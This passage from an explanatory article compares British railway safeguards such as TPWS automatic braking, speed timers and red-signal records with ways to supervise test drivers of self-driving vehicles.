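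Automation could make the problem worse. TRL's *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* (2015) reviewed British drivers' tasks and considered how a newer European signalling system would affect their workload. *Detecting cognitive underload in train driving*, a conference paper from the same year, describes long runs at low speed as monotonous and frequent station stops as repetitive. It raises the concern that train driving may no longer demand enough attention to keep the driver alert.

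Under automatic train operation, a computer accelerates and stops the train while a person in the cab works the doors, watches the track and deals with faults. London's Victoria line has run this way since 1968. The job is closer to test driving than ordinary train driving is, but a metro operator has something to do at a station every few minutes, and a separate system keeps the train from running past a stop signal. A metro's safety record is therefore poor evidence of how well its operators monitor, since it can be excellent even if their attention drifts between stations.

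### Braking without the driver

Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. When a signal is red, a transmitter on the track beside it triggers the emergency brakes of any train that passes, and the driver can't prevent this by pressing a button.

At many signals, a second pair of transmitters further back checks the train's speed. The first transmitter starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the second before the timer runs out. The speed limit is the distance between the transmitters divided by the timer's duration. With transmitters 20 metres apart and a one-second timer, any train going faster than 20 metres per second (45 mph) brakes automatically.

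Britain put TPWS mainly at junctions and other places where a collision was most likely, and the signal at Elstow didn't have it. The train drivers' union Aslef said TPWS could have prevented the crash, according to the Morning Star newspaper.

The speeds recorded on the Corby train support the union. The train slowed from 76 to about 50 mph in 10 seconds, or by roughly 1.2 m/s². At that rate, a train doing 58 mph stops in about 290 metres. After the red signal, the Corby train needed at least 240 metres to speed up from 58 to 76 mph, even if it accelerated at an improbably high 1 m/s², and it then covered about 280 metres while braking. Emergency braking at the signal should therefore have stopped it more than 200 metres short of the other train.

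The wider accident record also supports automatic braking. In 1997 and 1999, trains passed red signals at Southall and Ladbroke Grove in west London, and the two collisions killed 38 people. Britain had largely finished fitting TPWS by the end of 2003, and for about two decades afterwards nobody died on the main line in a collision caused by a train passing a red signal. Better driver training and stronger trains also helped, and fatal collisions were too rare to estimate precisely how much TPWS contributed. The deaths stopped even though drivers still pass about 300 red signals a year.

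Since the Croydon tram crash, every British tram network has fitted equipment to control speed and detect inattentive drivers, or has a dated plan to do so, according to ORR. The speed control should work even if the driver is asleep. The other equipment can help only once it has detected a lapse in attention, and in-car cameras often can't detect that a driver's mind is wandering.

### Which lessons work on the road

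Trains run on fixed routes, and drivers normally see a warning signal at least a full braking distance before they have to stop. A train driver who sees a red signal also doesn't have to wonder whether the train is about to stop by itself. A test driver has to judge the self-driving system's behavior in open traffic, sometimes with three seconds to act. Even an exact SPAD rate would therefore be a poor estimate of the share of silent failures that test drivers miss, and probably much too low.

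Waymo's patent application describes requests to press a button, which could reveal that a test driver has fallen asleep. But test drivers could learn to answer them out of habit, as train drivers can with alertness prompts.

Automatic braking is harder to copy. TPWS gets its information from the signalling, whereas an independent braking system on a car has to detect obstacles with its own sensors, so it will miss some hazards and sometimes brake when nothing is there. False alarms cause trouble on railways too. Turner reports that the stationary train at Elstow had stopped after an AWS warning sounded wrongly at a green signal, which left it in the path of the train behind.

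On the road, a needless stop can cause a rear-end crash or injure the test driver. But an imperfect system can still catch a hazard that the prototype and its driver have both missed. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, but the company kept it off whenever its prototype was driving.

Speed control is the railway safeguard that transfers best to self-driving test vehicles, because it doesn't depend on recognising a pedestrian or predicting what another driver will do. Even if the test driver fell asleep, a simple controller separate from the prototype's software could hold the vehicle to a set speed on each road and block sharp steering commands at high speed, like the one that sent TuSimple's truck into a barrier.

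Test companies could also record what their drivers miss, as railways do. Software could search every drive for moments when the vehicle came too close to something or broke a traffic rule, whether or not the test driver reacted. Someone would then have to watch each clip and decide whether the driver should have taken over. This process would be slower and less exact than detecting a train that has passed a red signal, but it would give a company its first count of the hazards its drivers missed without consequence.
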